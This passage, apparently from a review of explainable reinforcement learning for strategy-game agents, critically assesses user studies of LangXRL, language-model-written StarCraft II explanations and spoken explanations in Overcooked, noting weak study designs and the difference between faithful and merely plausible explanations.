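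The differences are large, but the study doesn't show that the sentences caused them. Participants saw the baseline's explanations as plain text, while LangXRL came with a replay, highlights of important earlier moments, and a way to edit what an agent had observed and see how its behaviour changed. Wu and colleagues also don't mention varying the order of the two methods, so practice may have helped whichever came second. They had no group without explanations and report no significance tests.

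The paper's numbers are inconsistent, so they call for caution. The abstract gives gains of 25.1% for driving and 16.9% for combat, but the table shows differences of 21.9 and 13.7 percentage points, which are relative gains of 32% and 27%. Fourteen people playing ten rounds each would play 140 rounds, but none of the four success rates corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 140.

The planted faults probably favoured LangXRL too. An overridden action does not come from the policy, so a sentence based on the policy's influences may not match it. One developer looked for such mismatches, for example a soldier that attacked although the system had highlighted its low health. The baseline gives a human-sounding reason for any action it receives, including a planted one. When a network makes its own mistake, the action and the explanation come from the same calculation and may agree.

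With both tasks combined, participants rated LangXRL's explanations as more consistent with the agents' behaviour than the baseline's (a median of 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.0), but slightly harder to understand (4.5, compared with 5.0).

### Sentences written by language models

Language models can write more varied explanations than a template allows. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained one to explain individual units in StarCraft II battles. The model reads a record of four consecutive moments with the last action missing, and writes an analysis. It earns a reward if the analysis helps to identify the missing action. Yang and colleagues withhold the action because the model could otherwise earn the reward just by naming it.

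They then gave the explanations to GPT-4o, an older language model, which inferred the right action 76.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 58.2% with explanations from a model trained only to imitate examples. Some explanations still named the action outright, but when the researchers masked those words, accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 74.3%. Yang and colleagues do not report GPT-4o's accuracy without an explanation.

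Forty-five people also took part in an evaluation, but the published results cover only mathematics questions. No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested explanations written by language models for RTS agents trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o is a poor substitute for players because it doesn't have to watch a battle while it reads and may respond to wording that people would ignore.

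One of the published examples also shows that a correct prediction doesn't make the accompanying explanation correct. A soldier moved north with no enemies in sight. Before the reward training, the model predicted a move east to realign the formation. Afterwards, it predicted a move north to reach a better vantage point or avoid threats. Either of these last two reasons would suit almost any direction, and there is no evidence that vantage points affected the output of the soldier's network.

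### Separating persuasion from explanation

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the agent decides, and plausible if it sounds convincing to people. Yang and colleagues claim faithfulness only in the sense that their explanations reproduce the agent's behaviour, because they do not analyse its network.

People can spot some false explanations without help. In the LangXRL study, a participant who knew nothing about reinforcement learning noticed that the baseline had attributed a car's acceleration to a green light when the light was red. But the screen does not show the network's reasons. A developer with long experience of StarCraft II battles was impressed when LangXRL mentioned focusing fire on one enemy, a well-known tactic, and concluded that the explanation "truthfully reflects the real decision-making process". The developer had recognized a good reason for the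 action, but that does not establish that it was the agent's reason.

A direct way to check a plain-sentence explanation is to remove the supposed cause and run the agent again, as with counterfactual states. If the agent still acts the same way, the explanation is probably wrong about the cause, though the agent may have had two reasons, each sufficient by itself. Users can try this themselves with LangXRL's editing function.

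*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 70 people that measured understanding separately from approval. Participants identified what caused an agent to fail in a crafting game, and the researchers also assessed their satisfaction, trust and mental effort. Because the comparison group received no explanation, the experiment can't show whether any fluent text would raise trust. A third group could test this by reading equally fluent sentences taken from a different agent. If their trust rose as much as it did among people given the real explanations, but they identified fewer causes of failure, the extra trust would have come from the writing.

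### Explanations while the game is running

LangXRL's users could study a replay at their own pace. In the Overcooked experiment by Fernandes and Sardinha, people received explanations while they played alongside the agent. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve soup in a shared kitchen. It is not an RTS game, because it has no enemy, army or economy, but like an RTS game it keeps running while people take in an explanation.

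The agent has a hierarchical policy. At every step, a network called the manager picks one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a second network carries it out. The explanations report the manager's choice, so they come from the decision process itself. In a pilot test, eight students found constant reports overwhelming. The final system therefore sent messages only at certain moments, such as when the player blocked the agent's path or the agent switched subtasks, and at least six seconds apart.

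The 38 participants played four 80-second rounds. One group received no explanations, one read explanations at the bottom of the screen, and one heard the same words from a speech program.

| Average | No explanations | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Game score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent, 1 to 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

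Explanations did not significantly affect scores (p = 0.136), though scores tended to be lower with them. Text and speech explanations produced similar scores and workload ratings. Some people in the text group barely tested the explanations, including one who noticed them only in the last round.

Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, but the difference in improvement was not significant either (p = 0.087). If the scores are averages over the four rounds, the people who received explanations started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind. They may just have been recovering from an early distraction.

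The participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that such players quickly work out how to coordinate without help. They cite a Minecraft experiment by Rohan Paleja and colleagues, in which simple status reports helped novices while explanations made experts perform worse. Fernandes and Sardinha had too few inexperienced players to test this, so expertise remains a plausible explanation for their result.

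People who heard the explanations felt less of a bond with the agent (p = 0.003). This was the clearest effect, and it remains significant after correcting for the 13 scales tested. However, the shorter conference version by Fernandes and Sardinha reported no significant effects on any of these ratings. The speech group had only ten people, and the quality of the computer voice varied between browsers.

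Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the weaker bond to the agent sometimes announcing one subtask and then doing another. This can happen because the manager can choose a different subtask at the next step. One participant in the text group complained that the agent kept saying it would do one thing and then did something else. The announcements were faithful to the manager's choice at that moment, but they didn't reliably predict what the agent would do. Speech may have made this mismatch harder to ignore.

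In the collaborative StarCraft II scenario, people benefited from learning which action came next, but they had studied the explanations before choosing their own moves. Someone playing live with the agent needs the announced plan to last long enough to act on. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore propose a manager that commits to its choices for longer, along with a model of the human player. One participant wanted the agent to say "Get out the way" instead of describing its own task.

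Another option is to explain between rounds. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes a teamwork experiment in which some players view the agent's policy as a decision tree after each round, and one group can also edit it. Players can then read the explanation without being distracted from the game, but an RTS match may not have a natural break until the plan has already succeeded or failed.
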